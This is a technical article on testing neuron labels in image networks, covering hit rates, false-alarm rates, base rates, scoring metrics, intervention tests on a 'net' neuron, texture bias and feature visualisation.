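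For each neuron, the researchers collected the images with at least 80% of its maximum activation and those with at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in every image. A program matched these objects to a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia and searched for a category, or a combination of two, that covered the first set but not the second. It ranked the candidates by coverage, the share of images that a candidate sorts correctly.

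Two features of this procedure make look-alikes easy to miss. First, it ignores images that activate the neuron at between 20% and 80% of the maximum, so a wall that activates a "net" neuron half as strongly as the best net doesn't affect the label. A November 2026 paper, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, uses the same cut-offs and also discards images with zero activation. Second, coverage is a weak score when there are few strong images. With 10 strong images and 990 weak ones, a label that fits none of the thousand would still have 99% coverage.

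To check the labels independently, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each one and ran the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron above zero, "regardless of how much or how often it activates for non-target images". This rule tests only the hit rate, so a neuron that fired on every image would pass under any label.

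Twenty neurons passed, with 19 different labels between them. Neuron 1, labelled "cross walk", was one of the better ones, firing on 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7%) and on 28.9% of the images from searches for other labels. The researchers looked at some of the false positives and suggested that other parts of roads had activated the neuron. Several also showed bushes or plants, and the neuron fired on 48% of the images for the program's third choice of label, "bushes, bush". Road markings might be look-alikes, but bushes are more likely to be a co-occurring feature, since they grow beside roads and don't resemble a crossing.

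The researchers also ran a Mann-Whitney test on held-out images. It ranks all the images by activation and checks whether those matching the neuron's label tend to rank higher. Nineteen of the 20 neurons passed. The exception was neuron 0, labelled "building", which fired on 89.0% of building images and 72.3% of the others.

### Error margins and base rates

A follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, focuses mainly on the false-alarm rates. They measured each neuron's response to images that did not show the labelled thing, using four activation thresholds: above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum. The figures below are percentages.

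| Label and neuron | Hits, above zero | False alarms, above zero | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation, 43 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| Building, 0 | 89.0 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Buffet, 62 | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Cross walk, 1 | 88.8 | 28.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The "central reservation" neuron fires on nearly every image. If 1% of images showed a central reservation, 1.1% of the images that made the neuron fire would show one. The paper also lists "mountain" as a label for this neuron, with a hit rate of 99.4%.

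Raising the threshold to 40% of the maximum cuts the neuron's false-alarm rate from 85.0% to 19.7%. But the published tables give hit rates only at the zero threshold, so they don't show how many central reservations the neuron would still detect at higher ones. Even a false-alarm rate of 2.9% would not be a good result if the hit rate had fallen to 3%.

Requiring several neurons to fire together is another way to cut false alarms. Dalal and colleagues tried this with neurons that had similar labels, because there are too many possible groups of 64 neurons to test them all. The last column here gives the predictive value calculated with the formula, assuming that skyscrapers appear in 1% of images.

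| Neurons firing on "skyscraper" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 1.8% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 2.6% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.2% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 5.9% |

Using four neurons together produces less than a quarter of the false alarms of neuron 22 alone, and still detects four in five skyscrapers. Adding a threshold of 20% of the maximum lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.9%, though there is again no corresponding hit rate.

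Combining the neurons helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 individually fire on 54.9%, 70.4% and 51.6% of the other images. If these errors were independent, all three would fire together on about 20% of those images, but they do so on 29.1%. Some images must tend to activate several "skyscraper" neurons at once, perhaps because they share a pattern such as rows of windows, and combining the neurons can't remove false positives that they all share.

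The hit rates also warrant some caution, because the single and group figures presumably come from different sets of images. The paper reports a hit rate of 94.4% for neuron 63 alone and 96.9% when neuron 22 must fire too, but an extra condition can't increase the number of hits.

Dalal and colleagues call the false-alarm rate a label's error margin and interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. Their example is the "buffet" neuron, which fires above 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that firing above this threshold indicates a buffet, and that this detection is wrong "in at most about 12.374% of cases".

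That would follow only if buffets were extremely common. If they appear in 1% of images, then at the zero threshold the neuron's 83.6% hit rate and 32.7% false-alarm rate give a predictive value of

$$\frac{0.836 \times 0.01}{0.836 \times 0.01 + 0.327 \times 0.99} \approx 0.025$$

About 97.5% of detections would be wrong. At the 20% threshold the hit rate cannot be higher, so the predictive value is at most 6.4% and at least 93% of detections would be wrong. The error margin would equal the share of wrong detections at that threshold only if more than half of all images showed a buffet. *ConceptLens* (2024), a tool from the same line of work, displays error margins as bar charts, and a user who takes the bars as a measure of confidence could make the same mistake.

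The researchers also checked whether their error margins held on other images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, added missing labels to 1,050 images from ADE20K, the collection used to train the network. At an activation threshold of zero, false-alarm rates were often much lower than with Google Images, and the rate for "central reservation" fell from 85.0% to 44.9%. But the rate for "buffet" rose from 32.7% to 40.1%. At the 20% threshold it doubled from 12.4% to 25.8%, so the stated false-alarm rate was too low. For "cross walk" at the 40% threshold, the rate rose from 1.5% to 9.8%.

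Dalal and colleagues concluded from significance tests that the Google error margins hold or improve on ADE20K. Of 132 combinations of label and threshold, 72 passed the first test. But many of those had a higher false-alarm rate on ADE20K than on Google Images, including 11 of the 23 labels that passed at the 60% threshold. The tests therefore don't show that an error margin is a safe upper limit.

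A neuron's false-alarm rate varies so much between image collections because it depends on which images without the labelled object each collection contains. A "net" neuron, for example, would have different rates on holiday photos, kitchens and brick walls. Anyone quoting such a rate should also describe the images used to measure it.

### A replication with another network

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different scene dataset, SUN2012, and a different network, InceptionV3. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, compared with 20 in the original study. Twenty-nine of those 32 also passed the Mann-Whitney test.

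Confirmation still depended only on the hit rate, and 18 of the 32 confirmed neurons had false-alarm rates above 50%. The "crosswalk" neuron was again one of the most selective, with 81.3% hits and 23.4% false alarms. A neuron labelled "fence" had 98.8% hits and 77.9% false alarms. If 1% of images showed a fence, the neuron's firing would raise the probability of a fence only to about 1.3%. It still passed the significance test because a modest difference in activation is enough, and its mean activation on held-back images was 2.96 for fences and 1.80 for the rest.

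Some of the false alarms may come from overlapping labels. Six neurons were labeled "snowy mountain" and a seventh "snow, mountain". Since the other images came from searches for other labels, pictures of snow on mountains would count as false alarms if the first six neurons fired on them. Overlap can't explain the "fence" result. A related study, *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), had similar figures. One confirmed "bathtub" neuron fired on every bathtub in the test and on 52.0% of the other images.

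Sen Sarma and colleagues present the result as evidence that the method transfers to a new dataset and network. The method does produce labels with high hit rates on both, but the false-alarm rates suggest that many of these labels are far too narrow to describe what the neurons respond to.

### Which scores detect a bad label

A single score that combines the rates would make labels easier to compare, and researchers have used many such scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts 18 of them into one framework. Each score compares the neuron's activation on each image with a record of which images show the labelled thing. The paper then introduces errors into that record in two ways and checks whether the score falls.

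The missing-labels test removes a random half of the marks from a good label, as if "net" had been replaced with something too specific. The extra-labels test doubles the number of marks by adding them to random images, as if the label had become too general. A score passes a test if it falls by at least 0.001 in more than 90% of cases, both on real neurons and on simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly.

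A score can stay high even when the label is wrong. Suppose a simulated neuron fires on exactly the 1,000 photographs with nets in a set of 100,000. If we erase half the marks for nets, the neuron still fires on all 500 photographs that remain marked, so the hit rate is still 100%. If we instead double the marks to 2,000, every photograph that activates the neuron is still marked, so the predictive value is still 100%. Accuracy, the share of all photographs on which the neuron and the label agree, drops only to 99.5% in the first case and 99% in the second. For a concept in one image out of 10,000, the change in accuracy would be negligible.

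The table gives the percentage of cases in which each score fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fails |
| Hit rate | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fails |
| Average of hit rate and (1 − false-alarm rate) | 64.2 | 99.5 | Fails |
| Chance that a labelled image activates the neuron more than an unlabelled one | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fails |
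| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate (recall) and the predictive value (precision), so it is low if either is low. IoU here is the number of hits divided by the number of images that have the label, fire the neuron or both. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Correlation and cosine similarity use the activations themselves and need no threshold. No other score clearly passed both tests, although two were borderline.

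Several failures are relevant to the studies above. Coverage, the score used for the concept-induction labels, is accuracy on the strong and weak images. Ranking labels by the average in the fourth row always produces the same order as ranking them by informedness, which was 0.82 for the monarch neuron. The probability in the fifth row is the AUC that Bouanani and colleagues reported for their projection method.

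Most of the failing scores have trouble with rare concepts. In the simulations, nearly all of them worked when the concept appeared in at least 10% of images, but lost sensitivity as it became rarer.

| Score | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Informedness | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| IoU | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Correlation | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Informedness favours the loose threshold, at which 85% of the firings are wrong. The three scores that passed the tests favour the strict one. (The correlation here treats the neuron as simply on or off.)

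The choice of images can also make a good scoring method unreliable. Some studies calculate correlation from a mix of random images and the images that activate the neuron most strongly. With 25 of each, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test, because it fell in only 60% of cases.

A second comparison used neurons whose correct label the researchers already knew, such as those in a network's final layer. It measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and AUPRC 0.84. A drawback of cosine similarity is that, unlike correlation, it changes when you add a constant to all of a neuron's activations. Final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones, so this ranking is less certain than the results of the two tests.

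Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, because the extra labels are added to random images, most of which don't activate the neuron, while a look-alike activates it by definition. However, the paper repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of random images and got nearly identical results.

### What the strongest images can reveal

The most common human check is to show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This check has the zero for predictive value in the extra-labels column. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets. Its strongest images show dogs and cats, so the label "animal" fits all of them. Images of bears, monkeys and flamingos, which don't activate the neuron, would show that the label is too broad, but they are never among the strongest images.

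Similarly, a neuron that fired only on volleyball nets would get a perfect score for the label "net". To find out that the label is too broad, we have to test the hit rate on other nets, such as fishing nets and hairnets, and see that the neuron does not fire on them. More strong images would not reveal this, because they would all show volleyball nets.

Look-alikes cause the opposite problem, a label that is too narrow. If a neuron fires on both nets and grids, "net" describes only some of what activates it. The strongest images can reveal this error if they include the look-alikes. In the example, 600 nets, 400 grids and 95 other images are above the strict threshold. If all three kinds were spread evenly over the range of activations, about 22 of the 60 strongest images would be grids, and anyone looking at them would notice. But if every net activated the neuron slightly more than every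 grid, the 60 strongest images would all be nets and the label would look correct.

The hit rate is measured only on images of nets, so it is the same whether the neuron fires on every tiled wall or on none. The Google Images test for confirming labels therefore can't show whether the neuron also responds to other grids, and neither can the tests with generated pictures. Look-alikes such as tiled walls affect only the false-alarm rate and the predictive value, and measuring those requires images of things other than nets.

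### When the raters make mistakes

Checking the whole range of activations requires people to label many images, and a low base rate is a problem here too, because wrong positive labels can outnumber correct ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that workers on Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13% of the time when asked whether a concept was present. If errors were equally likely on every image, one worker labelling ImageNet's whole validation set for one class would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 images that show it and wrongly mark about 6,500 others, so most of the neuron's apparent misses would be the worker's mistakes.

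Labelling the whole set with three workers per image would also cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. To reduce this cost, Oikarinen and colleagues used a model similar to CLIP to estimate how likely each image is to show the concept. They were more likely to send workers an image if both this estimate and the neuron's activation were far from their averages. They then weighted each answer to correct for the uneven sampling, which avoided the bias that the mixture of strong and random images had introduced into the estimated correlation. Their method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. Sampling by activation alone was less efficient than their method but much more efficient than uniform sampling.

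Bayes' rule, which also gives the predictive value, was used to account for workers' errors. The model's estimate serves as the base rate for each image, and each worker's answer raises or lowers it according to the 13% error rate. One "yes" for an image that almost certainly has no net therefore still leaves the probability low. This saved a further factor of about five. The final design used 90 images per neuron and two workers per image, at $0.72 per label. Because the result partly depends on the model's estimates, a model that mistakes lattices for nets would carry some of that error into the result.

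They used this method to test five ways of labelling neurons on 100 random neurons from each of two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The best was a version of Linear Explanations (which fits concepts to a neuron's activations) limited to one concept per neuron. Its average correlation was 0.21 on the ResNet-50 and 0.24 on the transformer. Without the model's estimates in the Bayesian step, the figures were 0.18 and 0.15.

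A correlation of 0.21 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Remaining errors in the workers' answers probably lower the figure somewhat, and a label that is either present or absent can't reflect fine differences in activation. Two methods that used large language models to write more detailed descriptions did no better overall than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those methods use only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so their descriptions are too specific to cover its weaker responses.

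## Finding which visual feature drives the response

A false-alarm rate can show that a "net" neuron often fires on tiled walls, but not which feature of the walls triggers it. Identifying that feature requires changing one part of an image at a time and checking whether the activation changes too.

### Five explanations for neuron 465

Kondapaneni and colleagues found neuron 465 while comparing a ResNet-18 with a larger network, a ResNet-50. They tried to use the ResNet-18's neurons to reproduce an internal pattern that the ResNet-50 had for volleyball players in action, and neuron 465 was among the six that contributed most. They described the neuron by looking at image patches that activate it, three of which show grid-like textures.

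The patches in the comparison came from images that at least one of the networks had classified as volleyball. If the neuron's own patches come from the same images, as seems likely, then nets, balls, players and sports halls appear together in the source photographs. Looking at more of them won't show which one matters. At least five explanations fit what the researchers saw:

- The neuron responds to a repeated mesh, meaning thin lines that cross at regular intervals, whatever they are made of.
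- It responds to a high-contrast boundary, such as the white tape along the top of a net against a dark wall.
- It responds to the net as an object, with its mesh, tape and posts in the right arrangement.
- It responds to the sports hall around the net.
- It has two unrelated triggers: grids, and something else in volleyball scenes, such as the tape.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for six proposed tests, which Kondapaneni and colleagues did not run. The first three apply to a photograph of a net and, for comparison, one of a tiled wall. "Holds" means the activation changes no more than it does after an edit of the same size to an unimportant part of the image.

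| Test | Repeated mesh | Boundary | Net as an object | Sports hall | Two triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint out the crossing lines, leaving any tape and posts | Falls | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds for the net, falls for the wall |
| Blur the lines lightly | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds for the net, falls for the wall |
| Widen the spacing | Changes with the spacing | Holds | Holds while it still looks like a net | Holds | Changes only for the wall |
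| Replace the hall with a pale sky | Holds | Falls | Holds | Falls | Depends on the trigger in the net |
| Return a wall patch to its full photograph | Holds | Holds | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Show a drawn grid on plain grey | Fires | Fires no more than for a single line | Stays quiet | Stays quiet | Fires |

No single test separates all five. Painting out the lines would lower the activation of both a mesh neuron and a net-object neuron, but only the mesh neuron should fire on a drawn grid. If a neuron has two unrelated triggers, the same edit would affect its responses to the net and the wall differently. The fifth test should compare activations at the positions covering the wall, because averaging over the full photograph dilutes a local response.

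The neuron's apparent response to balls high in the air needs a separate test, because the neuron may be responding to the ceiling of the sports hall, where girders or rows of lights can form a grid. Painting out the ball in one copy of the image and the ceiling in another would show which the neuron responds to.

### Covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) measured how well people who have studied a neuron's strongest images can predict how a change to an image affects the neuron. They took photographs that strongly activate a neuron in Inception-V1, an older image network, and covered part of each one with a 90-by-90-pixel square in the average colour of the pixels it hid. They tried every position for the square and kept the copies with the highest and lowest activation.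 Participants had to say which of the two copies activated the neuron more.

Some participants first saw nine feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Others saw photographs that strongly activate the neuron, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images. Participants were right 68% of the time with the synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the other kinds, and 60% with none, compared with 50% for random guessing.

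The references therefore added at most eight percentage points, since always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered scored 63% without any information about the neuron. Two researchers who had designed the task did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, so people may do better with a neuron that depends heavily on one visible part. But even when choosing between the best- and worst-placed squares, people were wrong about a third of the time, which is a good reason to run the tests instead of predicting their results.

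Square covers are also too imprecise for some of the tests. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 90-pixel square covers 16% of the area and could hide the mesh, the tape and a player's hands together. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely a cover can isolate the part that matters. A mask that follows the cords would be better, but whatever fills it can also affect the neuron. Plain grey may create a new high-contrast edge, and random pixels add a texture. A fall in activation is stronger evidence that the neuron responds to the cords if it occurs with several fillings.

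### Pairing a look-alike with the real thing

Occlusion shows which part of one image matters, but not whether the same feature matters in another. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) developed a method that compares two images directly. They applied it to regions of the macaque brain where neurons fire mainly for bodies but also for certain objects. As with the net neuron, they wanted to know what the unexpected object shares with the usual category.

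Researchers recorded neural responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in different poses. Each recording site picked up the combined activity of several neurons. For each site, they trained a model that passes a picture through a ResNet-50, extracts feature activations $a$, and predicts the response as a weighted sum, $\hat{y} = \sum_i a_i w_i$. A large weight $w_i$ means that feature $i$ matters for predicting that site's response.

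The next step is to find the body picture that best matches an object that excites the site. The method multiplies each picture's feature activations by the weights, which gives a list $u$ for the object and a list $v$ for the body picture. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

An invented example with three features shows what the weights do.

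| | Crossing lines | White tape | Glossy surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Tiled wall | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Weight for the neuron | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without the weights, the similarity between the net and the wall is 9/25, or 0.36. With them, the two lists become (3, 0.8, 0) and (3, 0, 0.8), and the similarity rises to 9/9.64, or 0.93. The crossing lines account for all of the similarity, because each of the other features is absent from one of the images.

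Finally, the method computes a map for each feature showing which pixels in each image would increase it, then adds up the maps, weighting each by its feature's share of the similarity. The result highlights image regions with features that are present in both pictures and important to the neuron. The total strength of a map can't exceed the similarity $s$, so a poorly matched pair gives a faint map.

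The models were trained only on responses to bodies, but their predictions for objects correlated significantly with the recorded responses at 93.7% of sites in one region and 95.3% in the other. This is good evidence that bodies and objects drive the sites through some of the same features. In the maps, long object parts often corresponded to arms and shoulders, and stubby objects to crouched bodies. The same object appeared to excite one site through a part resembling a leg and another site through a part resembling a torso.

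Some objects excited a site strongly but shared no visible feature with any of its preferred body pictures. Either the neurons respond to something missing from those pictures, or the model failed to capture what they respond to. The published examples come from sites where the model predicted object responses well, so they probably show the method at its best. The accuracy of the maps also depends on the accuracy of the model. Lappe and colleagues suggest testing the maps by showing the monkeys only the highlighted fragments, but had not done so.

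The same approach could help decide whether neuron 465 has two unrelated triggers. A researcher could fit a model to the neuron's responses to many photographs of nets, then use it to predict the responses to tiled walls. Accurate predictions would suggest a shared feature, whereas a model that worked well on new photographs of nets but failed on tiled walls would suggest a separate trigger.

### One trigger or several

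Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for how clearly a neuron's strongest patches fall into separate groups. They take the 50 strongest patches, convert them to CLIP embeddings and sort these into two to five clusters. The index is a product of three parts:

$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}$$

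$\hat{S}$ measures how well separated the clusters are, and $\hat{Q}$ measures how closely they match the image classes. $\hat{D}$ measures how much better each cluster fits its best text label than its second best. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means no better than chance. One high-scoring neuron in a ResNet-50 had nearly equal numbers of patches showing column-like structures and patches showing foliage. A lower-scoring neuron responded consistently to dog faces.

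A high score doesn't prove that the triggers are unrelated. Suppose a neuron responds only to repeated mesh, and half its strongest patches show nets while the other half show tiled walls. CLIP would probably put them in two separate clusters, with different classes and labels, although a single visual pattern drives the response to both. The score would then be high because the index measures whether the objects in the patches differ, even if they look alike.

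Gupta and Kumar then ran a causal test on ten neurons that scored high on the index. They took the patch of an image that most activated the neuron, replaced it with another patch, and measured the change in activation at that position. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it.

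The last result does not fit their interpretation well. Both clusters consist of patches that strongly activate the neuron, so if the neuron had two triggers, replacing one with the other should have kept the activation high. Perhaps a patch from the other cluster did not match its new surroundings, which also affect a neuron this deep in the network. In that case, the swap tested the patch and its context together.

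The index also has problems. Gupta and Kumar randomly rotate the embeddings to find the chance level for $\hat{S}$. But rotation preserves every distance between the embeddings, so the rotated patches form the same clusters as the originals and can't serve as an unstructured baseline. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the full index separates real neurons from random data in the last stage of the network. The text gives 0.599, while the table gives 0.987 (0.5 would be chance). The ranking of neurons is unstable too, since rankings based on 40 and 50 patches have a correlation of only about 0.42. For now, the index is useful at most for shortlisting neurons for closer study.

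A more informative swap would replace only the pattern, for example by filling the frame of a volleyball net with tiles at the same spacing and contrast as the mesh. A neuron that responds to the mesh pattern should stay as active as before, while one that responds to the net as an object should become less active.

### Features that have to be missing

All the methods so far look for something in the image that raises the activation. A neuron may also respond more strongly because something is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers its activation:

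$$f(x \text{ with the concept}) < f(x \text{ without it})$$

A neuron with one positive and one negative weight can respond more strongly to an enlarged patch of a photograph than to the whole photograph. Suppose it adds the activation of a "crossing lines" neuron and subtracts that of a "bathroom fittings" neuron. An enlarged patch of tiles activates the lines neuron at 3 and the fittings neuron at 0, which gives 3. If the full photograph also contains taps that activate the fittings neuron at 2, the result falls to 1.

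This complicates the test of returning a wall patch to its photograph. According to the table, the response should fall if the neuron responds to nets as objects, but it would also fall if the neuron responds to mesh and is suppressed by bathroom fittings. Adding taps to a photograph of a net would help distinguish these two explanations. The taps should reduce the response if fittings suppress the neuron, but there is no obvious reason for them to do so if it responds to nets as objects.

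Hesse and colleagues tested for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and inserted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the average activation.

| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that activates the neuron most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
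| One that activates the neuron least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches cut the average by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, although each covers about 5% of a 224-pixel-wide image. Random patches, which disturb the image in a similar way, cut it by about 10%. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the average fell from −0.14 to −0.18 with random patches and to −0.24 with the least activating ones.

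For several ResNet-50 neurons, the suppressing patches showed a class closely related to the one the neuron helps recognise. For example, one neuron important for the Border Collie class responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of another large dog, the Leonberger. Similarly, a volleyball-net neuron might respond to mesh in general, but less strongly when there are signs of a football goal or a tennis court. It would then look more selective for volleyball nets in full photographs than in patches.

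The images that activate a neuron most strongly can't reveal a feature that suppresses it, because they lack that feature. The least activating images can, but only if the researcher records the activation before the network sets negative values to zero. After that step, an unstimulated neuron and a suppressed one both give zero. *Letting the neural code speak (2026)* uses both the most exciting and the most suppressing images to study neurons in the macaque visual cortex. The method is to describe these images in words, generate new images from the descriptions, and test the new images on a computer model of the neurons.

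### Why texture can stand in for an object

In a 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and others used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks tended to classify these images by texture, whereas people tended to classify them by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

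Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the "texture" in the combined images included parts of outlines, and that it filled the background as well as the object, which made it the stronger signal. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted overall shape by cutting images into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

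| Removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Modern training considerably reduced this drop in accuracy, so the architecture can't be the only cause. The pattern also depends on the images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs relied more on texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like textures from above.

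These results don't settle what happens with nets, because a mesh is both a texture and a set of local shapes. Burgert and colleagues define texture partly as "repetitive patterns", which would include a mesh. But their texture filter preserves strong edges, so a dark net against a pale wall would probably survive it. Even on ordinary photographs, the filter left about half of the measured texture and removed about a fifth of the measured shape. Gaussian blur left only about 35% of the texture but removed a third of the shape. Blurring a net is therefore likely to weaken its outlines along with its mesh.

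Shuffling could be a seventh test for neuron 465. In a 224-pixel image, each square of a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A mesh with lines 10 pixels apart would still have several complete cells in each square, but the tape, posts and overall arrangement would be broken up. If the neuron kept firing, it would be responding to the mesh and not to the whole net. Lappe and colleagues note that neuroscientists have done something similar with face-selective neurons, which kept responding to face-like objects in scrambled images where people could no longer see a face.

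The debate over texture continues. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond (2026)* gives further examples of combined images in which the supposed texture contains recognisable shapes. It also sets out the usual score:

$$\text{Texture bias} = \frac{N_{\text{texture}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number of images for which the network names the texture's class, and $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number for which it names the shape's class. Other answers don't count toward the score. A network tested on 1,000 images therefore has a texture bias of 75% whether it names the texture in 30 and the shape in 10, or the texture in 600 and the shape in 200.

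*Mitigating Shortcut Learning (2026)* reports that a ResNet-50 classified 55.1% of combined images by texture when the shape was familiar, and 70.3% when the shape came from outside the classes it had learned. A network has no correct label for an unfamiliar shape, so part of the increase may reflect the lack of a better answer. Still, as with a net neuron and a wall, a familiar pattern may have more influence on the result when an image shows something outside the network's classes.

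All these experiments measured the outputs of whole networks. They make it plausible that a neuron would respond to a mesh wherever it appears, but they can't show that neuron 465 does.

### Agents that edit images

Running every test by hand for hundreds of neurons would be slow. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and others introduced in 2024, automates the work with an AI agent that writes and runs its own experiments. *AnyBottle*, a paper from October 2026, still uses MAIA to label the internal units of image models. The agent can retrieve the real images that activate a unit most, generate images from text, edit existing images and measure the unit's activation on any of them. Its instructions recommend small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time. After 25 rounds, it has to give a description and a label.

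*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent (2025)* describes a successor called SAIA, which adds a final check. SAIA proposes visual attributes that a model may depend on and tests them with generated and edited images. It then tests its conclusion on a newly generated set of images and decides whether to stop or run more experiments. SAIA studies a model's prediction scores and not just single neurons, but the same procedure would work for either.

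Such agents can run the tests that labelling from the strongest images leaves out, such as removing the mesh from a net or drawing a grid on a plain background. Which tests they run depends on the hypotheses they generate. An agent that starts from 15 photographs of nets may test different nets and never try a wall. Giving it a list of rival explanations and requiring at least one test that could rule out each would reduce that risk.

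Reliability has also been a problem. *Beyond Top Activations (2025)* evaluated MAIA with GPT-4o and found that its first run produced no description for about 10 neurons in a ResNet-50 and about 20 in a vision transformer. Some models other than GPT-4o couldn't write code that ran. GPT-4o is now old, so current agents should fail this way less often. But much of these systems' evidence comes from artificial images, and a better model doesn't remove that weakness.

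### When the test image misleads

Feature visualisations are the most extreme kind of artificial image, since they are made only to activate the neuron. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) gives three reasons to be cautious when interpreting them. Even if the visualisation for neuron 465 showed a lattice, the neuron might not detect meshes.

Researchers showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation. A neuron that responds to feathers still works normally on photographs, but on synthetic images the circuit replaces its output with another neuron's, so its visualisation might show a doughnut. Doing this to every neuron in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

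The second result matters more because few researchers have to worry about sabotage. Geirhos and colleagues compared how photographs and visualisations of the same class activate each layer of an unmodified Inception-V1. In roughly the first two-thirds of the network, activations for cat photographs resembled those for "cat" visualisations about as much as they resembled those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity to the visualisations rose only in the last third. The visualisations therefore activate the same final neuron as the photographs, but largely through different processing in earlier layers. The test used last-layer neurons, whose correct classes are known, so it doesn't directly measure how this applies to a hidden neuron like 465.

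The third reason is mathematical. Even perfect visualisations show only where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and many different functions share both. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 for any image is off by at most 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for a general neural network, no method of predicting activations from the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. They recommend using visualisations only for exploration, so a lattice in the visualisation would be a good reason to test the mesh hypothesis but would not confirm it.

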